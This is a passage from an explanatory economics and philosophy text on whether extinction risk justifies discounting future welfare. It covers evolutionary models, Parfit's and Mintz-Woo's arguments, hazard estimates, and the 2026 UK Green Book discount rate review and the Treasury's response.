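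The example needs catastrophes with rapid recoveries in between. As evidence that disasters on this scale happened, Robson and Robalino cite a genetic study which suggests that the number of our ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. But the study also estimates that the population stayed at the lower level for about 100,000 years, and such a long stagnation would have lacked the fast growth that favours early births. Robson and Robalino themselves note that the episode calls for models in which bad years come in runs.

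Theorists also disagree about when shared risk matters. In a model by Robatto and Szentes, people can have children at any moment and face the same birth and death rates at every age. Under these assumptions, a shared risk to those rates harms a lineage no more than an independent risk does. Robson and Samuelson later showed that the difference generally returns once fertility or mortality depends on age, as it does in humans. The case for treating sudden disasters separately seems stronger. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017) finds that evolution should produce less tolerance of shared risk when the risk is an instantaneous drop in population.

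Some experimental evidence suggests that people dislike shared risks. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino in which people chose how many boxes, up to 50, to put in a stack. A laser then fired at a random height. If it missed, they earned money for every box, and if it hit the stack, they got nothing. People playing alone stacked 19.5 boxes on average. They took slightly less risk when the same laser also decided what 30 others would earn, and the difference was about as large as the usual difference in risk-taking between men and women. The extra caution disappeared when the experiment was designed so that their winnings rose as the others' fell. But the experiment measured caution, and people can dislike a shared risk without becoming less willing to wait.

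### Can evolution explain a response to extinction risk?

Growiec and Prettner extend this reasoning to extinction, arguing that a genetic lineage fully discounts the risk because no lineage can survive the end of the species. The extension is doubtful because natural selection works on differences between lineages. Suppose a patient lineage and an impatient one both face a 1% yearly chance that everyone dies. As long as humanity survives, the ratio of the two lineages' sizes is the same as it would have been with no extinction risk.

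Robson and Samuelson exclude extinction by assuming that some share of the population always survives. Their result still indicates what would happen as that share shrinks, because the evolved discount rate does not depend on how many people a shared disaster kills, provided the disaster spares no age group. The economist Jason Collins gives a starker example in *Impatience and aggregate risk* (2013), where a single coin toss decides whether everyone has two children or none. If no one has children, the population dies out and its time preference makes no difference. Time preference matters only if the population doubles, because any delay is then a disadvantage. Impatience in his example therefore comes from the doubling. If the population merely held steady in the years without a disaster, the chance of extinction would not add to impatience.

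The expected number of gene copies includes the factor 1 − M, so a planner who wanted to maximise that number would discount for extinction. But selection does not maximise it. In Collins's example, the expected population stays constant for ever, while the actual population is almost certain to die out.

Selection might still have produced a reaction to extinction risk indirectly. A disaster that killed one band of hunter-gatherers and spared the others changed the bands' relative numbers, so impatience when one's own group was threatened could have spread. Robson and Robalino suggest that evolution might also have made people adjust to signs of danger around them, but they add that this would require repeated exposure to the different environments, which human extinction cannot have provided. At most, people who hear that extinction has become more likely might react as they would to news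 that they personally are likely to die sooner. Their reaction to M would then match their reaction to m, whereas Growiec and Prettner predict a stronger reaction to M among people with descendants.

### Should governments count people's altruism?

A government deciding how much to invest for future generations could use its citizens' rate, M + m(1 − a). If a is 0.11, that rate gives utility a century from now a weight of 0.31. If the government instead treats the welfare of all generations equally and discounts only for extinction, the weight is 0.90. The weight therefore depends heavily on whether individual altruism should affect the social rate.

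Economists often infer how much people care about the future from how much they save. Nesje argues that this understates their concern, because people also care about other families' descendants. Suppose there are two families, and each gives its own children a weight of 0.6 and the other family's children a weight of 0.2. Together, they want the next generation to count for 0.8, but each family saves only for its own children, so its saving reflects only the 0.6. One family's extra saving also pleases the other, but neither considers this when deciding how much to save, so both would prefer an agreement to save more.

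The gap narrows at longer horizons. In the example, a family gives its own grandchildren a weight of 0.67 for each unit it gives its children, and this ratio keeps rising towards 0.8 with later generations. It rises because the family cares about the other family's children, who in turn care about the first family's grandchildren. Nesje applied the model to Nordhaus's utility discount rate of 1.5% a year, which was based on market behaviour. Adding concern for other families' descendants equal to 10% or 20% of the concern that saving reveals would lower the rate to 1.2% or 0.9%, and raise the weight on utility a century ahead by 34% or 81%.

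Nesje's result depends on people being unable or unwilling to save for other families' children. It also assumes that the present generation's wishes determine what society should do, and the figures assume that public investment does not displace private saving. Concern for other people's descendants gives childless people a reason to value the years after their death, but it cannot offset extinction, which would eliminate every family's descendants at once.

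Ekeland and colleagues studied governments that each represent the people alive at the time and cannot bind their successors. They found that in a fishery, successive governments settle on the same stock of fish whether they care about the unborn a great deal or very little, and only complete indifference leads to a different stock. The result requires the benefit from fishing to be proportional to the catch, so that each government moves as fast as it can towards its preferred stock. It may not hold for decisions where each extra unit brings less benefit, such as ordinary saving.

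Eden concludes more generally that altruism hardly matters to the social rate once society also counts the wishes of past generations. Suppose parents give their children's utility a weight of ½, and society adds up everyone's welfare without discounting. The children's consumption then counts for 1½, once for themselves and a half through their parents. The parents' consumption also counts for 1½, because their own parents cared about them in the same way. The altruism cancels out, leaving only society's own discount rate. If society discounts only because of extinction, that rate is M, whatever the value of a.

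The cancellation is exact when the population grows at a constant rate. Eden then tested it using past population figures, United Nations projections to 2100 and an assumed decline of 0.1% a year after that. If society does not discount the welfare of future generations, ignoring altruism makes the annual discount rate on consumption utility wrong by at most 0.01 percentage points. Even if society discounts their welfare at 10% a year, the error is at most 0.15 points. The result fails if society discounts future generations more steeply than parents discount their own children, because distant ancestors then carry so much weight that their preferences determine the long-run rate.

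The least obvious assumption is that the wishes of the dead count. Eden argues that if welfare means getting what one prefers, leaving out the dead would treat people's preferences about their descendants differently from their preferences about themselves. If welfare means what people experience, the case is weaker, since nothing done now can affect the dead. A government could still have good reason to honour their wishes as a rule, because people alive today benefit from trusting that later governments will honour theirs. Without such a rule, and if society does not otherwise discount future generations, ignoring altruism makes the discount rate too high by about 0.25 percentage points over 25 years and 0.07 over a century.

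Eden's result covers trade-offs in consumption between generations whose sizes are fixed. She warns that altruism may matter when policies lead to different populations, because how much people care about having children may affect the value of population growth. Policies that reduce extinction risk do lead to different populations, since they change how many generations there will be.

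## Extinction as the only reason to discount future welfare

In Eden's result, society's rate comes down to M only if extinction is its sole reason to discount. The argument for that position starts from equal concern for every generation and still arrives at a positive discount rate. It has four premises:

1. A unit of welfare matters equally whenever it occurs.
2. A planner should rank plans by expected total welfare, which means multiplying the welfare in each possible future by the probability of that future and adding up the results.
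3. Once humanity is extinct, it makes no difference which plan the planner chose.
4. The plan does not change the chance of extinction.

A planner who accepts all four should multiply the welfare of people in year t by the probability that humanity survives to year t, and should not discount it any further. At a constant hazard M, this is again the weight (1 − M)^t. The argument holds whether future lives are good or bad. If a waste dump would poison people in 500 years, their suffering gets a weight of 0.61 at a hazard of 0.1% a year, because there is a 39% chance that nobody will be alive then.

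### Does the date of a life matter?

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) made most of this argument in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought it clear that the time at which people live "cannot affect the value" of their happiness, so utilitarians must care about posterity as much as about their contemporaries. The only exception he allowed was for uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether the people affected will exist.

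Ramsey did not need an exception for extinction, because he assumed that his community lasts for ever. He named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor he had left out, but only because they destroy savings. He wrote that they can destroy the principal as well as the interest, which makes the return on saving negative. In the Ramsey rule, a war that destroys factories lowers the return i and leaves survivors who badly need whatever remains. The risk of extinction instead raises δ, because there may be nobody left to benefit from saving.

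Any further discount on welfare treats people differently according to when they are born. At 2% a year, a life that begins 35 years from now counts for half as much as an identical life that begins today. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) claimed that at a 5% rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct ratio is about 280 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion, but his point still holds.

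Some economists defend pure time preference anyway. In 1999 Kenneth Arrow gave two reasons, both taken from Tjalling Koopmans. The first concerns a world that never ends. Suppose the present generation can make an investment that pays a small return every year for ever. If all years count equally, the total return is infinite, so however much the generation gives up, it should give up more. Koopmans had proved a general version in 1960. A complete ranking of endless streams of consumption must show impatience if small changes in a stream never make its ranking jump, and if a stream that is better at one date and worse at none always ranks higher. Koopmans had set out to describe a single consumer, and Arrow applied the result to society.

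Mintz-Woo (2019) reports in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* that the philosopher John Broome took the proof as a reason to drop the condition about small changes. Another solution is to include the chance of extinction, which makes the total finite. If each unit given up today yields 0.01 units a year for as long as humanity lasts, the expected return is about 10 units at an annual extinction risk of 0.1% and about 1 unit at 1%.

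This reply does not answer Arrow's second reason. He thought it wrong to demand very high saving from any generation, and a small extinction risk hardly lowers the saving required. In Dasgupta's simple economy, a δ of 0.1% could still require saving 98% of output. Mintz-Woo suggests that a low, positive rate may stop the future from overwhelming the present, but at 0.1% and with a constant population, all future years together still count for about 1,000 times as much as this one.

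Parfit answered that people who believe in a limit on sacrifice should apply that limit directly. Suppose the same sacrifice could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later. A discount rate adopted to limit sacrifice could lead us to prevent the minor one. Parfit's answer seems right, although it leaves open where the limit lies. Arrow himself wrote in 2007 that the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough to hold whatever the rate of pure time preference.

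Another defence of discounting appeals to family ties. Most people think they may favour their own children over strangers, and perhaps their grandchildren a little less than their children. Parfit replied that the weight given to later generations would have to level off above zero, because we owe something even to strangers, and that the discount would not cover grave harms. For example, it would be wrong for a government that expects its nuclear tests to kill several people to move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims are foreigners. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen rejects both objections and argues that moral philosophers agree on a zero rate partly because they have neglected reasons of this kind. A planner who represents only the present generation might favour its close relatives, but this reason is not available to a planner who values all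 generations equally.

### Discounting for probability instead of time

Parfit accepted one kind of discount, which he called a Probabilistic Discount Rate. "We ought to discount those predictions that are more likely to be false," he wrote. If radiation escapes in 400 years, people may by then have a cure, so the deaths we now predict are less likely to happen, but any that do happen will be as bad as deaths today.

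He gave two reasons for keeping probability and time apart. First, a discount for time misstates what we believe, because we think the distant harm is less likely, while the formula treats it as less important. Second, it gives wrong answers whenever probability does not fall steadily with time. Predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year, and some become more reliable. This second objection applies only partly to extinction. The chance that humanity is still alive can only fall as the date moves further off, but it need not fall by the same percentage every year.

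Broome raised a puzzle about discounting. People in Julius Caesar's time who discounted the future would have judged the deaths in the World Wars less important than those in Caesar's wars. We find that absurd, and they could have predicted that we would. The puzzle is serious if they discounted because they thought later deaths matter less, since they and we would then disagree about the value of the same lives. But if they had discounted for extinction at 0.1% a year, they would have given the World Wars a weight of about 0.14 only because they doubted that anyone would be alive to fight them. We know that people were, so we give those deaths full weight. This is Mintz-Woo's answer to Broome, and it works only for discounts that rest on uncertainty.

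The philosopher Simon Caney rejects even the discount for probability. Writing about climate change, he holds that society should do as much about a harm that is 85% likely as about a certain one. This has some appeal as a rule for likely harms, especially violations of human rights, which are Caney's main concern, but it can't be a general rule. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, there is a 0.7% chance that anyone will be alive in 5,000 years, and a society that ignored that probability would spend as much on protecting those people as on protecting its own children.

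### An equal chance of being anyone

Under the four premises, a planner should add up expected welfare, but the premises don't explain why that is fair. In the 1940s and 1950s, the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi independently proposed an explanation. They imagined a person choosing how society should be run without knowing which member they would be, with an equal chance of being any of them. A rational person in that position would want the highest average utility, which also gives the highest total if the population size is fixed.

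The device doesn't work if there is no last generation. Infinitely many possible people cannot all have the same chance of being picked, because the chances must add up to 1, and equal chances would add up to either zero or infinity. In 2020, Nicholas Stern and two co-authors fixed this by making a person's chance of being picked proportional to the probability that humanity survives long enough for their generation to exist. Everyone then has the same chance, given that their generation exists.

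Suppose that a million people are born every year and the extinction hazard is 0.1% a year. The expected number of people who will ever live is then a billion. Someone born this year has a one in a billion chance of being picked. Humanity has an even chance of lasting another 693 years, so someone born then has a one in two billion chance.

The co-authors proved that such a lottery exists exactly when the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. For a steadily growing population, this is Growiec and Prettner's condition that M must exceed the rate of population growth. The proof also requires utility to be bounded above and below. Without an upper bound, utility per head could double every 500 years, and with a hazard of 0.1% the expected total would be infinite even if the population never grew. If both conditions hold and people who never exist are assigned a utility of zero,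 the person choosing wants to maximise total utility, with each generation's utility weighted by its probability of existing.

Much of this conclusion is built into the assumptions, since an equal chance for everyone whose generation exists is already a form of equal treatment. The theorem adds an answer to Koopmans by showing that a complete and continuous ranking can treat generations equally if the planner considers only futures with a finite expected population. The ranking also covers policies that change how many people are born.

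The proof covers only hazards that people can do almost nothing about, such as the brightening of the sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. It leaves out dangers that foolish policy might create, so the discount rate it supports may be much lower than the 0.1% Stern used in 2007. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a species has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, which is roughly how long people have been farming. The natural risk is probably lower than that, although our survival so far is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because anyone who checks will find that their own species has survived.

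### Other events that cancel a policy's effects

Mintz-Woo argues that extinction is only one case of a more general reason to discount. Suppose a government is comparing two policies worth v₁ and v₂. With probability p, something will happen that leaves the world with the same value K whichever policy it chose. The policies' expected values are then (1 − p)v₁ + pK and (1 − p)v₂ + pK, and the difference between them is

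(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂)

K cancels out, just as the value of a world without people did for the irrigation scheme, and 1 − p acts as a discount factor on the difference between the policies.

An event is a reason to discount future welfare if its probability does not depend on anything in the government's model and the value of what follows does not depend on the policy chosen. Extinction meets both conditions for most climate policies. So would all of humanity moving to other planets, because lower sea levels on Earth would no longer help anyone. A plague with survivors does not, because the harm it does depends on how many people there are to infect, which earlier policies affect.

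Mintz-Woo estimates a discount rate of 0.12% a year for climate policy by adding three hazards: 0.1% for extinction, taken from Stern; 0.01% for humanity leaving Earth; and 0.01% for people staying but living in ways that climate policy cannot affect, such as under domes. The method is more useful than the figure because the relevant hazards depend on the policy. People who moved to Mars would not benefit from a sea wall but would still benefit from a vaccine, so vaccine research should have a lower discount rate.

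Broome would rather list every possible future with its probability and value, so that everyone can see where the discount comes from. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would give the same answer as his own method, but points out that it requires a value for human extinction, K, which is hard to agree on. His method avoids the need for K only when a policy leaves the chance of extinction unchanged, because K then cancels out. Work on whether to prevent extinction, such as the philosopher David Thorstad's, therefore needs its own model.

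### How large is the hazard?

The Stern Review rejected impatience as a reason to discount and set δ at 0.1% a year to account for the chance that humanity will not recognisably survive, for example because of a meteorite or a nuclear war. This rate implies a chance of nearly one in ten within a century, which even philosophers who agree with Stern's reasoning can find surprisingly high. The British government uses a rate ten times higher, 1% a year, for catastrophic and systemic risks, but that rate covers more than extinction.

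Published estimates usually give a probability for a whole century or for the years up to 2100. The table converts them to yearly rates, assuming a constant hazard, and shows the weight each implies for welfare 100 and 1,000 years ahead.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Weight at 100 years | Weight at 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% by 2100, Mintz-Woo's low case | 0.06% | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Stern Review | 0.10% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
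| 10% by 2100 | 0.13% | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Ord, one in six per century | 0.18% | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Martin Rees, even odds by 2100 | 0.71% | 0.49 | 0.0008 |

Mintz-Woo says that an estimate of 10% is not unusual among people concerned about these risks, citing Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg. People who worry about extinction are more likely than others to publish a number for it, so such estimates are probably biased upwards. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation even odds of surviving to 2100, so his estimate, like Ord's, covers more than extinction. Mintz-Woo converts it to 0.42% a year, which is too low. At that rate the chance of extinction between 2019, when he wrote, and 2100 would be only 29%. The correct rate is about 0.85% counting from 2019, or the 0.71% in the table counting from 2003.

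All of these numbers are informed guesses. Rees argues that the past is a poor guide to them, because no earlier generation had the technology to destroy itself. Even another century of survival would barely favour an annual hazard of 0.01% over one of 0.1%, because humanity's chance of surviving that long is 99% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher. Dasgupta has said that we shouldn't believe any model that assigns risks 100 to 200 years ahead.

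Estimates can also become outdated quickly. In 2019 Mintz-Woo set aside surveys in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050, because people had always predicted it 15 to 25 years ahead. After the progress of the past few years, that is no longer a good reason to treat AI as negligible in such an estimate.

### When the hazard itself is uncertain

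A planner who is unsure of the extinction hazard has to average the weights on future welfare that the possible hazards imply, as the dynasty that was unsure of M did. Martin Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) applied the same rule to uncertain interest rates and proved that the discount rate for the far future falls to the lowest possible one.

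The table applies this to extinction, for a planner who thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 0.01% or 1% a year.

| Years ahead | Weight if hazard is 0.01% | Weight if hazard is 1% | Average weight | Average yearly rate from today | Hazard in that year, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.39% | 0.28% |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.48 | 0.15% | 0.017% |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.00004 | 0.45 | 0.08% | 0.010% |

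The average of the two hazards is about 0.5%. A planner who used that figure would give welfare 1,000 years ahead a weight of 0.006, which is about 70 times too small. The error is negligible over thirty years, where the correct weight is 0.87 and the average hazard gives 0.86.

Weitzman's result, applied to interest rates, led to a long argument. Christian Gollier pointed out that if projects are compared by their value at a future date instead of today, the same averaging makes the long-run rate rise towards its highest possible value. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, resolved the puzzle by assuming that people choose their consumption optimally, and concluded that the rate falls towards its lowest possible value. The puzzle does not arise for extinction, because the weight on a year is the probability that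 humanity reaches it, and there is only one way to average a probability over two possible hazards.

A falling rate raises another worry, which goes back to Ramsey. He thought that only a constant rate is consistent with successive generations having the same preferences. If people in 1928 used a high rate for the first fifty years and a low one after that, they would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the low rate. People in 2000 who followed the same rule would compare those years at the high rate, and so would abandon the plan made in 1928.

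Uncertainty about the hazard need not cause this kind of reversal. In the example, people alive in 500 years will conclude from humanity's survival that the hazard is almost certainly 0.01%, and they will use a rate of about 0.017%, which is the rate today's planner would choose for them. Later generations would abandon the plan only if each one ignored the past and started again from even odds, which might be reasonable if a new technology had just created a new danger.

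Low hazards can also make the expected future enormous. In the example, humanity's expected future is about 5,050 years, and the low-hazard case accounts for 99% of that. If the planner instead thinks every hazard between 0 and 1% is equally likely, the expected future is infinite and Stern et al.'s theorem no longer applies. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the expected total grows extremely slowly with the time horizon. If the sun makes Earth uninhabitable in a billion years, the expected future is only about 1,670 years.

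The result is very different if the planner gives a positive probability to a hazard of exactly zero. If there is a 10% chance that only the sun will ever end humanity, the weight on future welfare stays at or above 0.1 until it does, and the expected length of humanity's future is at least 100 million years.

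## Disasters that leave survivors, and the British government's discount rate

The calculations so far cover only hazards that end humanity, but most disasters in history left survivors, who were often poorer. The chance of a war or a depression that makes people poor is a reason to save more, because savings are worth most to people who have lost much of their wealth, whereas the chance of extinction is a reason to save less. The British government put both kinds of disaster into a single term of its discount rate in 2003, and an independent review in 2026 concluded that the term might have the wrong sign.

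### Why the two risks have opposite effects

Suppose a community eats 100 sacks of grain per person each year, expects no growth and has no pure time preference. It can store a little extra grain that will keep perfectly whatever happens. If there is no risk of disaster, an extra sack next year is worth as much as an extra sack now, and the discount rate is zero.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that permanently cuts everyone's consumption by 40%. If μ in the Ramsey rule is 1.25, survivors living on 60 sacks get 0.6^(−1.25), or 1.89, times as much utility from another sack as they did before. The expected weight on a stored sack is therefore

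0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.89 = 1.009

The community should value a sack next year slightly more than a sack today, so its discount rate is about −0.9%. If the same 1% chance is instead a chance that everyone dies, that outcome adds nothing to the value of next year's sack, because nobody would be left to eat it. A sack next year is then worth 0.99 of a sack today, and the discount rate is about +1%.

In general, if a disaster has a yearly probability p and destroys a share d of consumption, it changes the discount rate on consumption by about

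−p[(1 − d)^(−μ) − 1]

An extinction risk of M raises the discount rate by M. Both results apply to the risk-free rate, which is the discount rate for a benefit that will be the same size whether or not a disaster happens.

Unlike extinction risk, the risk of a survivable disaster does not affect δ, because a unit of utility counts the same in a poor year as in a rich one as long as somebody is alive to have it. Such a disaster changes only how much utility a sack of grain or a pound will produce.

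The table shows the effect of different disasters that each have a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, with μ at 1.25.

| Disaster with a 0.1% yearly chance | Change in the risk-free rate |
|---|---|
| Consumption falls by 10% | −0.01 points |
| Consumption falls by 40% | −0.09 points |
| Consumption falls by 70% | −0.35 points |
| Consumption falls by 90% | −1.7 points |
| Everyone dies | +0.1 points |

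The effect grows without limit as the loss approaches 100%, then changes sign when there are no survivors. The formula is a poor guide to losses near 100%, because nobody knows μ for people on the edge of starvation and few investments would survive such a disaster. Taken literally, it implies that a slight chance of near-total ruin would justify almost any amount of saving.

Some disasters might either kill everyone or leave survivors who are poorer. The chance of extinction is a reason to save less, while the chance of poorer survivors is a reason to save more. If a catastrophe would cut survivors' consumption by 40%, the two effects cancel when it has a 47% chance of killing everyone. If that chance is lower, the catastrophe is a reason to save more overall. Someone who expects a nuclear war to leave most people alive but poor should therefore not use its probability to justify a higher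 discount rate.

The formula makes three assumptions that can matter as much as the size of the disaster. First, it assumes that the investment survives. If the disaster also destroyed 40% of the stored grain, the reduction in the discount rate would shrink from 0.9 points to 0.14. Second, it assumes that the loss is permanent. A 1% yearly chance of a permanent loss raises the value of a sack stored for fifty years by 56%, but the increase would be only about 9% if consumption always recovered fully after ten years. Finally, d is the loss of consumption per head, so a plague that killed a third of the population but spared the fields might raise the discount rate by leaving more food for each survivor.

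### Evidence from financial markets

Economists first used rare disasters to explain two puzzles about investment returns. Safe government debt has paid less than the Ramsey rule predicts, and shares have outperformed it by more than the standard model can explain. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors might be allowing for a small chance of an economic crash. Robert Barro developed the idea in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006). He found 60 episodes in 35 countries over the century, mostly connected with the world wars and the Great Depression, in which output per head fell by at least 15%. This implies a 1.7% chance of such a fall each year for each country, and the average fall was 29%.

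With μ at 1.25, those two averages reduce the risk-free rate by 0.9 points, much like the example above. Barro used a μ of 4, which makes the reduction about 5 points, or more if one counts the worst episodes separately instead of averaging them. The effect therefore depends heavily on μ, and a value that fits share prices may not be right for a government deciding how to treat future generations.

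His data cannot say anything about extinction. They cover only countries that survived, and all of the disasters in them lower the risk-free rate.

### How the Green Book arrived at 3.5%

The British government's rules for judging public spending are in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last revised in October 2026. Departments must follow it when they propose significant spending or new regulation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued that February, set the discount rate at 3.5% for the first thirty years of a project. This was the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for a term called L.

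The guidance described L as an allowance for "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal", such as a natural disaster unconnected with the project. L also included a small premium because projects tend to pay off best when incomes are high.

In December 2025 the government appointed Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to review the rate. They published their conclusions in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) on 30 June 2026, and traced the history of L in the longer *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*.

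The Treasury introduced L in 2003 as the chance of an event devastating enough to wipe out a policy's returns or change them beyond prediction. Its examples were new technology that made a project obsolete, natural disasters and major wars. It took the figure of 1% from four studies. Three measured the risk of individual death, including one by Erhun Kula in 1987 that used the average British death rate, which was 1.18% in 1975. The fourth, by David Newbery in 1992, used a perceived risk of the end of mankind within a century.

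Most of the evidence for L was therefore about individual mortality, which gives a government that cares about future generations no reason to discount if births replace deaths. The evidence about catastrophe also included disasters short of extinction. Freeman and Groom illustrate Newbery's approach with Rees's even odds of avoiding "a serious setback" this century. Many such setbacks would leave survivors, and by Freeman and Groom's own reasoning, the risk of setbacks that do so should lower the discount rate.

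The Treasury changed its definition of L several times but kept its value at 1%. The 2018 edition added to it a premium for projects that pay off best in good times, and the 2026 guidance no longer listed obsolescence among the examples.

### The sign of the catastrophe term

Freeman and Groom split L into its parts. They argued that the risk of obsolescence should go into the forecast of a project's benefits. If there is a 20% chance that a new technology will make a railway signalling system useless by 2050, its expected benefits after 2050 are 20% lower, but there is no reason to apply the same reduction to a reservoir. Using the standard model, they estimated that the premium for projects that do well in good times was at most 0.22% for a typical project.

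They concluded that the remaining part of L, catastrophe risk, belongs in the risk-free rate but could have the wrong sign, unless human extinction is imminent or individual mortality should count. Any extinction risk, however remote, raises the rate by its own size, so "imminent" is the wrong threshold. The total is positive only if this increase exceeds the reduction from disasters that leave survivors. Freeman and Groom put that reduction at 0.5 percentage points, so extinction risk would have to be above 0.5% a year, or 39% a century, to outweigh it. Of the estimates compared in the previous section, only Rees's is that high, and it includes disasters that people would survive.

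### What the review recommended

The table compares the Treasury's guidance of February 2026 with Freeman and Groom's proposal for projects of up to thirty years.

| Component | Guidance of February 2026 | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth (μ × g) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Sum so far | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
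| L | 1%, for catastrophic risk | 1%, as a risk premium |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

They lowered expected growth because consumption per head has grown by only about 1.5% a year over the past fifty years. They set the risk-free rate at 2% instead of 1.875% because they did not think the Ramsey rule was precise enough to rely on alone. The British government could borrow at slightly over 2% above inflation, and 2% also matched their survey of experts and much of the guidance other governments use.

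L stayed at 1%, but the reason for it changed. A risk premium is an addition to the discount rate for projects whose benefits are larger when people are well off. A new road, for example, carries more traffic in a boom than in a slump, so much of its benefit comes when an extra pound matters least to people.

Rare disasters also add to this premium. Suppose a disaster that destroys 40% of consumption also destroys 40% of a road's benefits. If the yearly chance of disaster, p, is 1%, the share lost, d, is 40%, and μ is 1.25, the premium is p × d × [(1 − d)^(−μ) − 1], or about 0.36 percentage points. This is within the 0.3% to 0.5% range that Freeman and Groom report for models with rare disasters. The risk of such a disaster therefore lowers the discount rate for a safe project, but the premium offsets part of that reduction for a risky one like the road.

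Their welfare models could justify a total premium of 0.5%, and their calculation from stock market returns gave 1.9%. They also considered the survey, in which the median answer from people outside government was 0.85%, and foreign guidance, which ranged from 0% to 2%. They settled on 1%, a compromise between estimates that differ almost fourfold. If they had relied only on the welfare models, on which the rest of the formula is based, the headline rate would have been 2.5%.

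### Projects that pay off in a crisis

Some projects are worth most when things go badly. Freeman and Groom call these social insurance projects, and give preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks as examples. They recommended a risk premium of −0.5% for such projects, which gives a discount rate of 1.5%. A department would need the Treasury's permission to use this rate.

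The negative premium is separate from the −0.5% adjustment for rare disasters in the risk-free rate, although the reasoning is similar. The −0.5% applies to every project, because any benefit that survives a disaster helps people who may have become poor, whereas the premium applies only to projects whose benefits come mainly in disasters.

The proposed rates fall for benefits further in the future, as the old ones did, because long-run growth is uncertain. The table shows what £1,000 of future benefits is worth today.

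| Benefit of £1,000 in | Guidance of February 2026 | Proposed standard rate | Proposed social insurance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | £356 | £412 | £640 |
| 100 years | £51 | £78 | £339 |

A lower discount rate is a clumsy way to value insurance, however, because its effect depends on when the disaster happens. In the example with a 40% loss, a pound received during the disaster is worth as much as £1.89 in normal times, whether the disaster comes next year or in thirty years. Cutting the rate from 2% to 1.5% raises the value of next year's benefits by 0.5% and the value of benefits in thirty years by 16%. It therefore barely raises the estimated value of a vaccine stockpile that is needed soon. Even in a disaster that cut consumption by only 10%, a pound would be worth £1.14, and benefits would have to be about 27 years away before the lower rate raised their value by as much.

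The alternative is to adjust the benefits, multiplying each pound by how much people will need it and then discounting at the risk-free rate. The United States government's 2023 guidance preferred this method. Freeman and Groom see no theoretical reason to favour either one and recommend that Britain keep adjusting the rate. The two methods are equivalent if the adjustment to the rate varies by date, but using the same half-point adjustment for every date gives a different answer.

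### What happened to extinction risk

Freeman and Groom say that the old L contained existential risk, mortality risk and the risk of obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". They account for obsolescence by reducing expected benefits, leave out individual mortality, and account for disasters through the two half-point adjustments and the 1% premium. Their formula has no separate term for extinction.

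For most public projects this makes little difference. Adding the Stern Review's hazard of 0.1% a year would raise the calculated risk-free rate from 1.875% to 1.975%, closer to the chosen 2%. Toby Ord's estimate of 0.18% for all existential catastrophes would raise it only to 2.06%. The uncertainty about growth is several times larger.

The omission matters more at long horizons. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, there is a 12% chance that nobody will be alive in 125 years to benefit from a project. Freeman and Groom recommend not using standard discount rates for projects that last longer than this, such as nuclear waste disposal. Officials would instead directly analyse how the project affects people's welfare at each date, and could then include the probability that those people exist.

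Freeman and Groom also recommended that the Treasury stop testing long projects with a second discount rate and instead require a statement of the undiscounted costs and benefits in each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. The February guidance required the test for projects longer than fifty years. Following Stern, the second rate left out the 0.5% for pure time preference but kept the 1% for L.

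The Treasury discounted health benefits at a separate rate of 1.5%, the sum of pure time preference and L. It left out growth because an extra year of life is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Including L made sense when it stood for extinction, which would remove future health along with everything else, but a risk premium on consumption does not belong in a discount rate on utility. Freeman and Groom recommended converting health into money, with a value that grows by about 2% a year, and discounting it like other benefits. On those figures, a healthy year of life fifty years ahead would have a weight of 0.68, compared with 0.50 under the February guidance.

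### What the Treasury adopted

Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported on 4 September that the Treasury would lower the discount rate. The Treasury published its formal response to the review with the budget on 28 October and updated the Green Book the same day. According to the University of York (2026), the headline rate is now 3%, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also agreed to review the rate every five years.

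The new headline rate does not depend on the new account of L. If the Treasury had kept the old formula and only lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, the rate would also have been 3%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.5% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. A standard project therefore gets the same discount rate over its first thirty years whether L stands for the end of the world or for the ordinary ups and downs of the economy. A pandemic programme gets different rates under the two accounts, because only the second gives a reason to lower L for projects that pay off in a crisis.

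## Whether fear of extinction makes people save less

A government can include extinction risk in its discount rate, but households and investors decide for themselves how much weight to give it. If they behave as the models predict, people who think extinction is more likely should save less, and widespread fear of it should push up interest rates. There is good evidence that people plan less for the future when they expect to die young, but much weaker evidence that they do so when they expect everyone to die.

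### How much impatience extinction could explain

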